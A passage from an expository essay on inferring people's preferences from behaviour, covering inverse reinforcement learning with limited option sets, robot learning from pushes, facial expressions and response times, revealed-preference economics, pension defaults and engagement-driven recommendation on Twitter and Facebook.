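In *I Know What You Meant* (2020), Jonnavittula and Losey give the opposite advice. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are so hard to use that the person's best attempt still spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any movement will infer that they like spilling coffee, because they chose none of the many movements that would have spilled less.

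Their argument for a short list is simple if the person always picks the best option available. That option is still the best on any shorter list that includes it, so shortening the list cannot rule out the person's true reward function. At worst, the list shrinks to the one thing the person did, and the observer learns nothing. Lengthening the list may add an option better than the one the person chose. The observer then gives the true reward function probability zero and may become certain of a wrong one.

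A person's demonstrations are a poor guide to their other options, because people who are teaching seldom demonstrate what they don't want. If someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29 per cent chance that they will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot generate alternatives that the person could probably have managed, by adding noise to the person's joystick movements, leaving some out, or making them steadier. A demonstration that spills three quarters of the coffee looks careful compared with these alternatives.

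Ten students then taught a real arm three tasks, including the one with the coffee. The robot inferred a reward closer to the intended one with the short list than when it assumed that people could demonstrate anything, and the students rated it higher. But the researchers had set up the controls so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted. This is a fair model of many assistive robots, but it is also bound to make a short list look good. Almost any demonstration will seem skilful if the robot compares it only with clumsier versions of itself, even one by a person who meant to tip the coffee out.

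The two papers also report different effects on the robot's confidence. In the grid simulations, robots with too short a list tended to be overconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a short list makes a robot more cautious. Their proof assumes a person who never errs, but their simulations with error-prone people mostly gave the same result. The results may differ because the grid study removed options at random, while Jonnavittula and Losey kept those that resembled what the person had done. A short list seems safer than a long one only if every option on it was really open to the person. A designer who cuts options without knowing this can end up with the mixture of extra and missing options that did the most harm in the grid simulations.

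A more recent experiment with people suggests that the set of options can be too narrow or too broad. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), Sagheb and Losey had 20 people each use a joystick to steer a robot arm in air hockey for two minutes, and they sometimes missed the puck. The robot learned to copy them rather than infer a reward, but it also had to account for what they might have done instead. It treated every movement within a certain distance of the actual one as something the person could have meant, and looked for the simplest behaviour consistent with all of these. Over 50 rounds of training, it hit the puck more often than robots trained with three other imitation methods. In three simulated tasks with the same 20 people, widening the range improved performance up to a point and then harmed it, because the robot began to smooth away what people had done on purpose. If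 the range far exceeded the real errors, the robot could do worse than one that copied every movement exactly. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to teach the same thing.

### Small errors and unnoticed doors

The large errors that Skalse and Abate traced to mild misspecification need not come from the list of options. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Misjudging β only rescales the rewards, so it does not affect this distance. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about where actions lead, the distance can reach about 0.5, which means the two reward functions are nearly unrelated. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be worse still. Two people who take chocolate 51 and 49 per cent of the time behave almost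 identically, yet the formula gives them opposite preferences.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling some out in advance might help, provided the true one isn't among them. A mistake about where actions lead can also amount to a mistake about options. Someone who believes a door is locked won't consider walking through it, even if the floor plan shows it as a way out of the room.

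Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, examine cases like this. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. The paper's bound on how much worse a robot can do because of this mistake is proportional to the difference between the real world and the world as Alice understands it, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. The multiplier is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so small misunderstandings can matter a great deal in long tasks.

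The researchers turned the story into mazes with passages that are easy to overlook. In the hardest case, the simulated walker does not notice the passages and reaches their preferred goal in only one of three mazes. Standard IRL inferred the wrong favourite with high confidence. A joint method, which inferred both what the walker wanted and whether they had noticed the passages, inferred the right one. The researchers also told 100 people that a walker might overlook a passage, then showed them the routes. About 98 per cent inferred the right preference in the easier cases, and 70 per cent did in the hardest. Their answers correlated more closely with the joint method than with standard IRL (0.970 against 0.757), though each correlation rests on only four scenarios. People seem able to allow for what someone else has missed, at least when they know what there was to miss. The researchers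 built that knowledge into the joint method by hand, and concede that real settings have far too many features for this.

### Inferring the options as well as the values

Economists have faced the same difficulty with shoppers. Purchases depend on what people came across as well as what they liked, and *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) warns that ignoring this confuses exposure with taste. A natural response is to estimate the consideration set, meaning the options a person actually evaluated, along with their preferences.

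Choices alone reveal nothing about preferences if the person could have considered any set of options. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) shows that an observer can then explain every choice by supposing that the person considered only the thing they chose. If Ana considered only chocolate in 8 of her 10 reaches and only fruit in the other 2, her preferences could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann ran into the same problem when they allowed any planner. With assumptions about how attention works, the method in *Revealed Attentional Interference* recovers a substantial part of a person's preference ordering, even from limited data. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) describes other restrictions that econometricians have used, such as a minimum size for the consideration set or a particular form for the preferences. It also notes that knowing someone's preferences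 may not be enough to work out how much they would gain or lose from a change if what they consider remains unknown.

An observer could also ask people which options they considered, but their answers introduce other biases. In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) examines an easier substitute, counting as options whatever the person has chosen before, according to travel-card or shop-scanner records. He proves that with enough data this recovers the right preferences if people follow the Boltzmann formula, which economists call the logit model, and if their probability of choosing each thing stays the same from one occasion to the next. Ana meets the second condition at her desk and in the shop separately, but not when an observer pools her choices from both.

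## What do movements, faces and response times reveal?

When Ana takes a chocolate, a camera could record what she took, the path of her hand, how long she hesitated and the look on her face. She chose the chocolate, at least in some sense, but she probably did not choose the exact path or the look. Researchers have still used signals like these to infer goals and preferences, because people give them off constantly without being asked.

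### What a reach minimises

Many theories of motor control assume that a reaching movement minimises some cost. On one theory, people keep the hand's motion as smooth as possible by minimising jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. On another, they minimise the scatter in where the hand lands, which comes from noise in the commands to the muscles. A researcher testing either theory assumes a cost, works out the cheapest movement and compares it with real ones. Inverse optimal control starts from the recorded movement and works back to the cost, usually by writing it as a weighted sum:

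C = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Each φ is a quantity totalled over the movement, such as jerk or effort, and each w is its weight. The method searches for weights for which the lowest-cost movement matches the recorded one. This is IRL with a cost in place of a reward and with forces at the joints as the actions. Doubling every weight leaves the lowest-cost movement unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

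*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to arm reaches with seven candidate costs, built from quantities such as joint speed, acceleration and turning force. It lets the weights change during the movement, on the assumption that people don't stick to one cost function throughout. The extra freedom can only improve the fit, but it makes the weights harder to interpret. If the weights shift halfway through Ana's reach, she may have started to minimise something else, or the seven candidates may omit what she was minimising all along.

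In 2004, the neuroscientists Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert measured how heavily people penalise misses of different sizes, rather than assuming it. They controlled how skewed people's errors were and watched how their average aim shifted in response. The size of the shift depends on the penalty. For example, a darts player's throws might land where she aims, except that one in five drifts 5 cm to the right. If she minimises the average squared error, she will aim 1 cm to the left. If the penalty grows with the size of the error to the power of 1.7, she will aim about 0.6 cm to the left. If she only wants to hit the bullseye as often as possible, she will aim straight at it. Körding and Wolpert found that the penalty grew roughly with the square of the error for small errors but more slowly for large ones. A single power of about 1.7 also described it well.

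### Is the cost a value?

An experiment in which money and accuracy favoured different aims gives some reason to doubt this. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, had people make 2,000 reaches each without seeing their arm. A cursor represented the hand, and the researchers shifted it sideways by a random amount from a skewed distribution, so that the aim with the smallest squared error was not the aim with the most hits. Some people saw only where the cursor had gone. Others also heard a pleasant sound and earned two Canadian cents whenever it hit the target. Both groups aimed in almost the same place, about a millimetre from the point that minimised squared error. In a second experiment, people who learned only whether they had hit the target aimed where they would hit it most often.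 Those who could also see their errors went back to minimising squared error, even though they were paid for hits and this aim produced fewer of them.

An observer who treated each aim as a choice would conclude that these people cared more about the size of their misses than about the money. It seems likelier that the nervous system corrects visible errors whether or not the person gains by it. This isn't conclusive, since two cents may be too little to care about. Cashaback and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people who could see their hand, and had to avoid a penalty area overlapping the target, did learn to aim where the payoff was highest.

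Effort is a harder case. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, people had to land a cursor as close to a target as they could, but they also seemed reluctant to depart from the movement they had planned. The researchers' model treats this as an additional cost, possibly because of the effort involved. People do care about effort, particularly if moving hurts. But if a robot passes Ana the bowl, the forces at her elbow no longer matter, and she loses nothing she wanted. She still wants what is in the bowl. Most of what inverse optimal control recovers from a reach seems to be costs that would disappear if somebody else did the moving. They are useful for predicting how she will move and for designing a prosthetic arm, but they give little idea of what she thinks is worth reaching for. Like Anscombe's man at the pump, she could not say why she contracted those muscles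 in that order.

### When a push is a correction

Someone who pushes a robot's arm usually has a reason. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, yielding to it and then returning to their planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that treats the push as information about the task. The robot converts the push into a complete path, as described earlier, and compares it with the path it had planned. It then adjusts the weight on each feature of the task, such as the cup's height above the table, in proportion to how much the two paths differ on that feature.

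Ten people tried the robot on three tasks in which it started with the wrong goal. It tilted a cup, carried the cup too high or moved it over a laptop. With learning switched on, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a result closer to the one they intended. Their average rating of whether the robot had understood what they wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. They did not find the robot any easier to predict.

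The paper describes people's interventions as "often intentional", but the model treats every force as intentional. If someone knocks the arm upwards while reaching for a pen, the robot will learn to carry cups higher. The experiment was unlikely to expose this problem, because the researchers showed people the desired path beforehand and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. They also gave the robot only two features per task, speed and the one that needed correcting. In a kitchen, a push that lowers a cup may also bring it nearer to a laptop, and the robot would have to infer which change the person wanted.

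If the person cares about something that isn't among the robot's features, the robot will attribute the push to a feature it does have. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a method for this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* and found that it reduced unintended learning when people worked with a real robot arm.

A push can also be counted as one action or many. The 2017 robot updates its weights at every moment of contact and treats these moments as independent evidence, so a longer push counts for more, even if the person was only being gentle. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) raises a similar objection about separate pushes. People often need several pushes to fix one mistake, and a robot that learns from each in isolation misses how they are connected.

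### Pressing the wrong key for the right reason

A deliberate movement can mislead an observer if the person making it is wrong about its effect. Suppose a player whose goal is on the left believes that the left key moves a spacecraft left, when in fact it moves the spacecraft right. Moving towards the goal is worth 1 more to her than moving away from it, and β is 1. An observer who knows only what the key really does will take each press as evidence, by 2.7 to 1, that her goal is on the right. After ten presses, that observer will wrongly favour the right by about 22,000 to 1. An observer who knows what she believes will favour the left by the same odds.

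*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) builds this into the Boltzmann formula by calculating Q from the transition function the person believes in, rather than the real one. Its method first learns the person's beliefs from their behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known. It needs several tasks with different goals, because with only one, an observer could explain anything the person did by supposing that they expected every key to take them straight to the goal. In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of people with false beliefs, whereas IRL that used the learned beliefs succeeded. Learning beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which the paper cites, about separating what people want from how they go about getting it.

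They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most players crashed often. Their key presses fit best with a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where the player would have expected each press to lead and fired whichever thrusters would actually get there. With the assistant, players landed more often and crashed less.

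The players' agreement with the survey statement "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50 out of 7, which was not a statistically significant increase. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They had always been able to press the keys they chose, but now pressing those keys had the effect they intended.

It is less clear whether the method found the players' beliefs. A player who knows how fast the game runs but has slow fingers might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the inferred beliefs against the real ones when the player is human. The assistance helped either way, but an observer would predict different behaviour under each explanation if the player had more time to practise or think.

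### Faces

People scowl at robot vacuum cleaners without meaning to tell them anything. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a program to learn from reactions like this. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, and they knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not why. A neural network then learned to predict from a few seconds of facial and head movements which of the three events had just happened.

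Cui and colleagues treat a facial expression as a symptom rather than a choice, so their mathematics doesn't need a list of the faces someone might have made, whereas a robot learning from a push needs a list of possible pushes. They learn from examples which expressions accompany good and bad events. This requires knowing how good each event was for the viewer, which is why they paid people according to the score.

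People's reactions gave real but weak evidence of how the events ranked. Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the films without being told what each event meant, and ranked the three events by how people reacted. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.21, and only one of them did significantly better than chance. The network also did better than chance on new recordings of the same people. A taxi that learned from viewers' faces as it drove scored better than a randomly driven taxi for nine of ten new viewers. When the researchers averaged the reactions of everyone who watched a robot try to sort cans for recycling, the network ranked the robot's attempts with a score of 0.70.

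All these people sat in a quiet room with nothing to look at but the machine. Elsewhere, the program would have to tell whether someone was frowning at the robot, at their phone or at a memory. Even a reaction to the robot can be ambiguous, since people smile from frustration as well as pleasure. The network learned how faces respond to winning and losing small amounts of money. The can-sorting result is some evidence that this carries over to another task, but the viewers' pay depended on the robot's score there too. The study didn't test whether faces respond the same way to things people value for other reasons.

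### How long a choice takes

Response times accompany ordinary choices, so they may be easier to interpret. People choose faster when the decision is easier. They take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and the same pattern appears in choices between colours, gambles and payments at different dates. A slow choice therefore suggests that the person was nearly indifferent. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference* that a single choice shows which option someone preferred but not how strongly, whereas the response time may show both.

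Response times can also solve a problem that choices alone cannot. Ana takes chocolate 8 times in 10 at her desk, but she may still like fruit more on average. Suppose chocolate appeals to her more by 1 on those eight occasions, and fruit appeals to her more by 9 on the other two, when she has a craving for it. Fruit is then worth 1 more to her on average. The Boltzmann formula excludes this possibility by assuming that the noise in her choices is symmetrical, and no record of her choices can show whether that assumption is true.

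Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can often settle the matter without any assumption about the shape of the noise. Let p be the probability that someone chooses x over y, and let Fₓ(t) and F_y(t) be the proportions of their choices of x and of y that take no longer than t. Then x is worth at least as much to them as y if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × Fₓ(t) for every t

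Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, whatever time limit we set, Ana must have made at least as many chocolate choices as fruit choices within it. If her two cravings for fruit led to very quick choices, she fails at a short time limit, and the observer can't conclude that she prefers chocolate. If her fruit choices were slow, she passes.

The proof assumes that stronger momentary preferences always produce quicker choices. Passing the test then means that, at every level of strength, preferences for chocolate are at least as common as preferences for fruit, so the average preference can't favour fruit.

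An observer who makes stronger assumptions can learn more from response times. Suppose the noise is symmetrical, and Ana takes chocolate 8 times in 10 whether the alternative is an apple or a plum. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the observer should then compare the quickest quarter of her chocolate choices in the two cases. If those choices take up to 0.9 seconds against apples but only up to 0.6 against plums, she likes apples more than plums, though nobody has offered her that choice. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair of options, the observer can calculate how often she would choose an apple over a plum.

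These results hold under some kinds of irregularity in the timing, but not if the link between speed and strength of preference is systematically reversed, as habit could cause it to be. If Ana reaches for chocolate without thinking while she is on the phone, and takes fruit only when she stops to consider it, her chocolate choices will be quick and her fruit choices slow. She will easily pass the test for preferring chocolate. Response times cannot distinguish a strong preference from a habit, which was the question in Ana's case.

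### Signals nobody chose

The main argument for using bodily signals is that they are plentiful and take no effort to give. They may also reveal a problem before anyone would bother to mention it. Cui and colleagues suggest using gaze and gestures as well as faces, and other researchers have tried magnetic signals from the body. A signal can be informative without being an action, as when the grip of Davidson's climber loosened involuntarily.

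But more data of this kind may not help an observer learn what a person would endorse. Ana's hand, her speed and perhaps her face all favour chocolate because they reflect her reaction to it at that moment. They largely repeat the evidence from the desk, and data from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second could outweigh her weekly shop by far more than her picks from the bowl did. A scowl would be safer to use as evidence that something has just gone wrong, which an assistant could then ask her about, than as evidence of what she wants in the bowl next month.

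People also have less control over these signals than over what they buy or say. Ana can refuse to answer a question, but some facial expressions last less than half a second, and she may not know that she has made one. Cui and colleagues warn that companies or campaigns could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, and use them to infer beliefs or to persuade more effectively. People who know that a machine is learning from their faces may change their expressions to influence it. A smile would then be an intentional action, and a program trained on spontaneous smiles would misread it.

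## What do purchases, clicks and defaults reveal?

A purchase seems a safer guide to someone's values than a scowl, because the buyer chose the item and paid for it when they could have kept the money. Economists have based much of their account of what people want on this kind of evidence since Paul Samuelson set out the approach in 1938.

### From "chose" to "prefers"

The theory of revealed preference starts with a test of whether a person's choices are consistent. Its best-known condition, the weak axiom, requires that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available, leaving ties aside. If someone's choices meet this condition across every set of options, an economist can rank the options so that the person always picks the highest-ranked one available. Economists call that ranking the person's preferences.

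Ana breaks the axiom every week, because she takes chocolate over fruit at her desk and buys fruit over chocolate in the shop. Many people regard such conflicts as mistakes. *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports a laboratory experiment in which people first stated, with money at stake, which consistency axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider any choice that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to satisfy the axiom. An observer who saw only their first choices would have inferred preferences that they later rejected.

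Consistent choices can mislead an observer too. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that no record of choices, however long, shows by itself what would make a person better off, because people may care about which options they have as well as which one they end up with. Ana might be happiest with a bowl that held only apples, yet take the chocolate whenever it is there because resisting it is unpleasant. Offering her a choice of bowls may not reveal this, because she might keep the chocolate to avoid admitting that she can't resist it, and still be happier if a colleague quietly removed it. Someone who felt no temptation and simply liked chocolate would make the same choices. By the same logic, even if a person always chooses cake over a painful death, her choices don't rule out that she would be happiest if somebody imposed the death on her without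 asking. We rule that out by common sense.

Kőszegi and Rabin don't conclude that economists should give up on choices. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they propose using some choices to find out what a person wrongly believes, and then using those beliefs to interpret the rest. Suppose someone sees a fair coin land heads six times and bets on tails next, even at worse odds. If she wants more money however the coin lands, she must think tails is likelier, which is the gambler's fallacy. She then asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the other way round. If she puts the probability of tails at 0.55, and B and H are the values of the two fruits to her, her request implies

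0.55B + 0.45H > 0.45B + 0.55H

which simplifies to B > H, so she prefers blueberries. An observer who assumed she knew the coin was fair would learn nothing, since either arrangement gives her each fruit half the time. Her preferences are, in Kőszegi and Rabin's phrase, "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior".

Reddy, Dragan and Levine also started with tasks whose goals were known, and used them to learn people's beliefs. Both methods need a setting in which everyone can agree on what the person wants. Money and coins provide one, but choices involving temptation often don't. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that, in simple settings, it may be impossible to distinguish someone who keeps chocolate nearby because she wrongly expects to resist it from someone who expects to give in but hates restricting herself.

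In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid theories of error and use only comparisons that hold however the choice is framed. Roughly, they count x as unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions these comparisons never form a cycle, so they can guide a decision on the person's behalf without overruling what the person chose. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the approach as a way to avoid unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying aims.

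This method is so cautious that it often gives no answer. It cannot rank chocolate and fruit for Ana. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, and a designer might discard the choices she makes while distracted by the phone. Even without those choices, she buys chocolate on two shopping trips in ten, so the method still cannot rank the two. The Boltzmann formula finds a preference for fruit in the same shopping record, but only because it treats those two trips as noise.

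### Is leaving a default in place an action?

A change to one company's pension plan provides a good test of how much framing matters, because it altered what happened to employees who did nothing but kept the same investment options. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied the 401(k) plan, an American retirement account funded from workers' salaries, at a large health-care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company automatically enrolled new employees and put 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out or chose something else. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this seems to have made little difference.

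Madrian and Shea compared employees who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Of those hired in the year before the change, 37 per cent were in the plan. Of those hired in the year after, 86 per cent were in the plan, and 61 per cent of everyone hired that year had exactly the default rate and fund. Only 1 per cent of the earlier employees had chosen that combination.

If we treat being in the plan as a choice and set β to 1, the Boltzmann formula implies that the earlier group valued staying out 0.53 more than joining, while the later group valued joining 1.82 more than staying out. The two groups were otherwise similar, so their wishes for old age probably did not differ this much. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank either option above the other for an employee who would have stayed out under the old system but stayed in under the new one.

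Some employees were probably putting off a decision. Among members the company had enrolled automatically, the share with the default rate and fund fell from 92 to 57 per cent over the first 15 months, as people got round to changing them. But hardly anyone left the plan after the first month, which suggests that most were content to be saving. Madrian and Shea conclude that many earlier employees who had not joined were also procrastinating.

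Other employees seem to have taken the default as advice. The company never automatically enrolled its existing staff, who still had to choose a fund themselves. Yet those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined before it. Filling in the form was an action on any theory, but it may have revealed more about what they thought the company recommended than about how much risk they wanted.

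An employee who considers the default and keeps it has the same payroll record as one who never opens the letter, though only the first is acting by Davidson's criterion. A system that counted only departures from the default as actions would give better-paid employees too much weight, because they depart more often. Madrian and Shea found that 74 per cent of employees earning under $20,000 kept the default, compared with 30 per cent of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. The default also influences people who depart from it. Of the members who had changed something, 30 per cent still kept all their savings in the money market fund, compared with about 6 per cent of comparable earlier employees.

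Records like these have become far more common. At Vanguard, a large American investment company, the share of retirement plans with automatic enrolment rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 56 per cent in 2021, according to *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023).

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

A video site that plays the next clip unless the viewer stops it has also set a default, and its log may record every clip as something the viewer wanted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens if a platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or hopes the host will take the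 bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one stream of clicks. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, which the paper calls moreishness, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains *v* on average from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability *q*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The average length of a visit, T, and its average net benefit to the reflective self, S, are

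T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the further items the user consumes because the impulsive self won't stop. The reflective self decides whether to visit, so the user stays away if S would be negative.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

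| Moreishness (p) | Average items per visit | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | No visit | 0 |

A platform that maximises time on the site will settle on 15 items, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If it goes any further, its most engaged user abruptly quits. The platform could instead have reached 14 items by leaving *p* at zero and offering content that held the reflective self's interest for longer. The user would then have gained 7 rather than 1, but the average visit would have looked the same in the log. Moreishness isn't always harmful, because if moreish items are also worth more to the reflective self, time and benefit can rise together before they diverge.

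In this model, opening the app is a better clue to a person's considered wishes than staying on it, but it shows only that they expect the visit to leave them no worse off. Even that inference assumes that people can predict how a visit will go. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes and stays for an hour could keep coming back even if each visit leaves them worse off. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state this assumption openly, but it is normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour cannot supply assumptions of that kind.

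### Clicks against stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. Twitter chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

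Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the newest tweets first. Yet participants rated the tweets that ranking chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. Both sets of tweets drew on the same person's Twitter account, so the fairly deliberate choice of which accounts to follow can't alone explain the difference.

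Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of tweets might be able to find civil opponents whom people would be glad to read. On this evidence, though, people favour their own political side at least as much in their stated preferences as in their clicks.

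In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues predicted that bias would be worst in choices people make without thinking. They asked 981 people online to choose four films from a list of recommendations, and randomly gave each recommender a name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow timer, while others had 5 minutes and a fast timer that showed milliseconds. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about 1 place higher than others, and the one trained on hurried choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

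A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. Own-group favouritism was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, neither statistically significant. The algorithm trained on hurried choices still showed more bias, at 3.3 places against 1.9 for the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices, which makes a faint bias easier to detect, and that ranking enlarges it. But this doesn't explain why the algorithm trained on hurried choices was more biased when the choices themselves were not, and ranking can also enlarge a difference that arose by chance.

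They also examined two of Facebook's algorithms. The News Feed learns from how people react to posts as they scroll, whereas People You May Know learns from whom they add as friends, a choice people say they think about more. In the United States, interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 users, who rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post. Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook placed those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. For 436 users who also went through their friend suggestions, the researchers found no such difference and could rule out one larger than 0.19 places. Among 200 users in India, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims and found a gap of 1.11 places in the News Feed. They again detected no gap in the friend suggestions, though the estimate was less precise.

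The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought goes into their data. The researchers also measured preferences differently. For friend suggestions, they asked users how familiar the person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend. The more direct evidence about clicks comes from 104 American users. Of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 44.7 per cent came from people of their own race. The figure was 50.5 per cent for the first ten posts Facebook showed them and 59.9 per cent for the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Their reactions and comments were therefore further from their stated preferences than Facebook's ranking was.

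The Twitter results show that slower judgement doesn't always reduce favouritism. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike preferring one's own race. If so, a designer who gave more weight to considered choices would reduce racial bias but preserve political bias.

### The inversion problem

Better prediction would not fix any of this, because an algorithm that predicted every click perfectly would reproduce the effects of whatever caused the clicks. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general difficulty that designers often want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's judgement, but have data only on behaviour. Before using the data, they need to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state, much as a submarine's crew uses the physics of sound to work out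 distances from the timing of echoes.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues discuss fatigue as well as temptation. A designer who trains a program on radiologists' diagnoses wants it to learn their expertise, but it also learns from the mistakes they make when tired. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such program that allows for this, and the data typically don't include how long the doctor had been working.

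A designer can try to infer people's preferences by comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on a post is more automatic than writing a comment, so where the two differ, clicks are probably the worse guide to what people value. Suppose people click on posts by friends from another group 6 points less often than on posts by friends from their own, and comment on them 4 points less often, and a survey scores clicking at 3 for automaticity and commenting at 2. If the trend continues in a straight line, a fully deliberate choice, scored at 0, would show no gap, and automaticity would explain the whole difference. If the trend flattens out below 2, some of the gap reflects a real preference. The data can't show which is right because they include no fully deliberate behaviour, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists rarely have theories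 precise enough to predict how the trend continues.

Another approach is to ask a small sample of users what they want, learn where their answers differ from their behaviour, and apply the correction to everyone else. Even a partial correction can help. People click on whatever is at the top of the search results, and search engines improved once their designers allowed for this, though nobody had worked out everything searchers were thinking. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes involving people more directly, with AI as a "thought partner" that helps them work out what they want.

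### In defence of behaviour

All these corrections treat considered answers as the standard, but people may misreport what they want. Someone might hesitate to tell an interviewer that they would rather not see posts from friends of another race. Agan and colleagues reply that their participants didn't know the study was about race. When 50 of them were asked to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. To hide a bias, participants would also have had to keep a running tally across dozens of ratings. This makes deliberate concealment unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that people sincerely rate posts as the person they would like to be, and then scroll past them.

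Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept that in familiar, predictable situations, practised automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially. Behaviour is also far more plentiful than survey answers, and it has some value as evidence. Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's rankings tended to put the posts people wanted higher up, despite the bias. Twitter's users also slightly preferred what its ranking chose for them overall.

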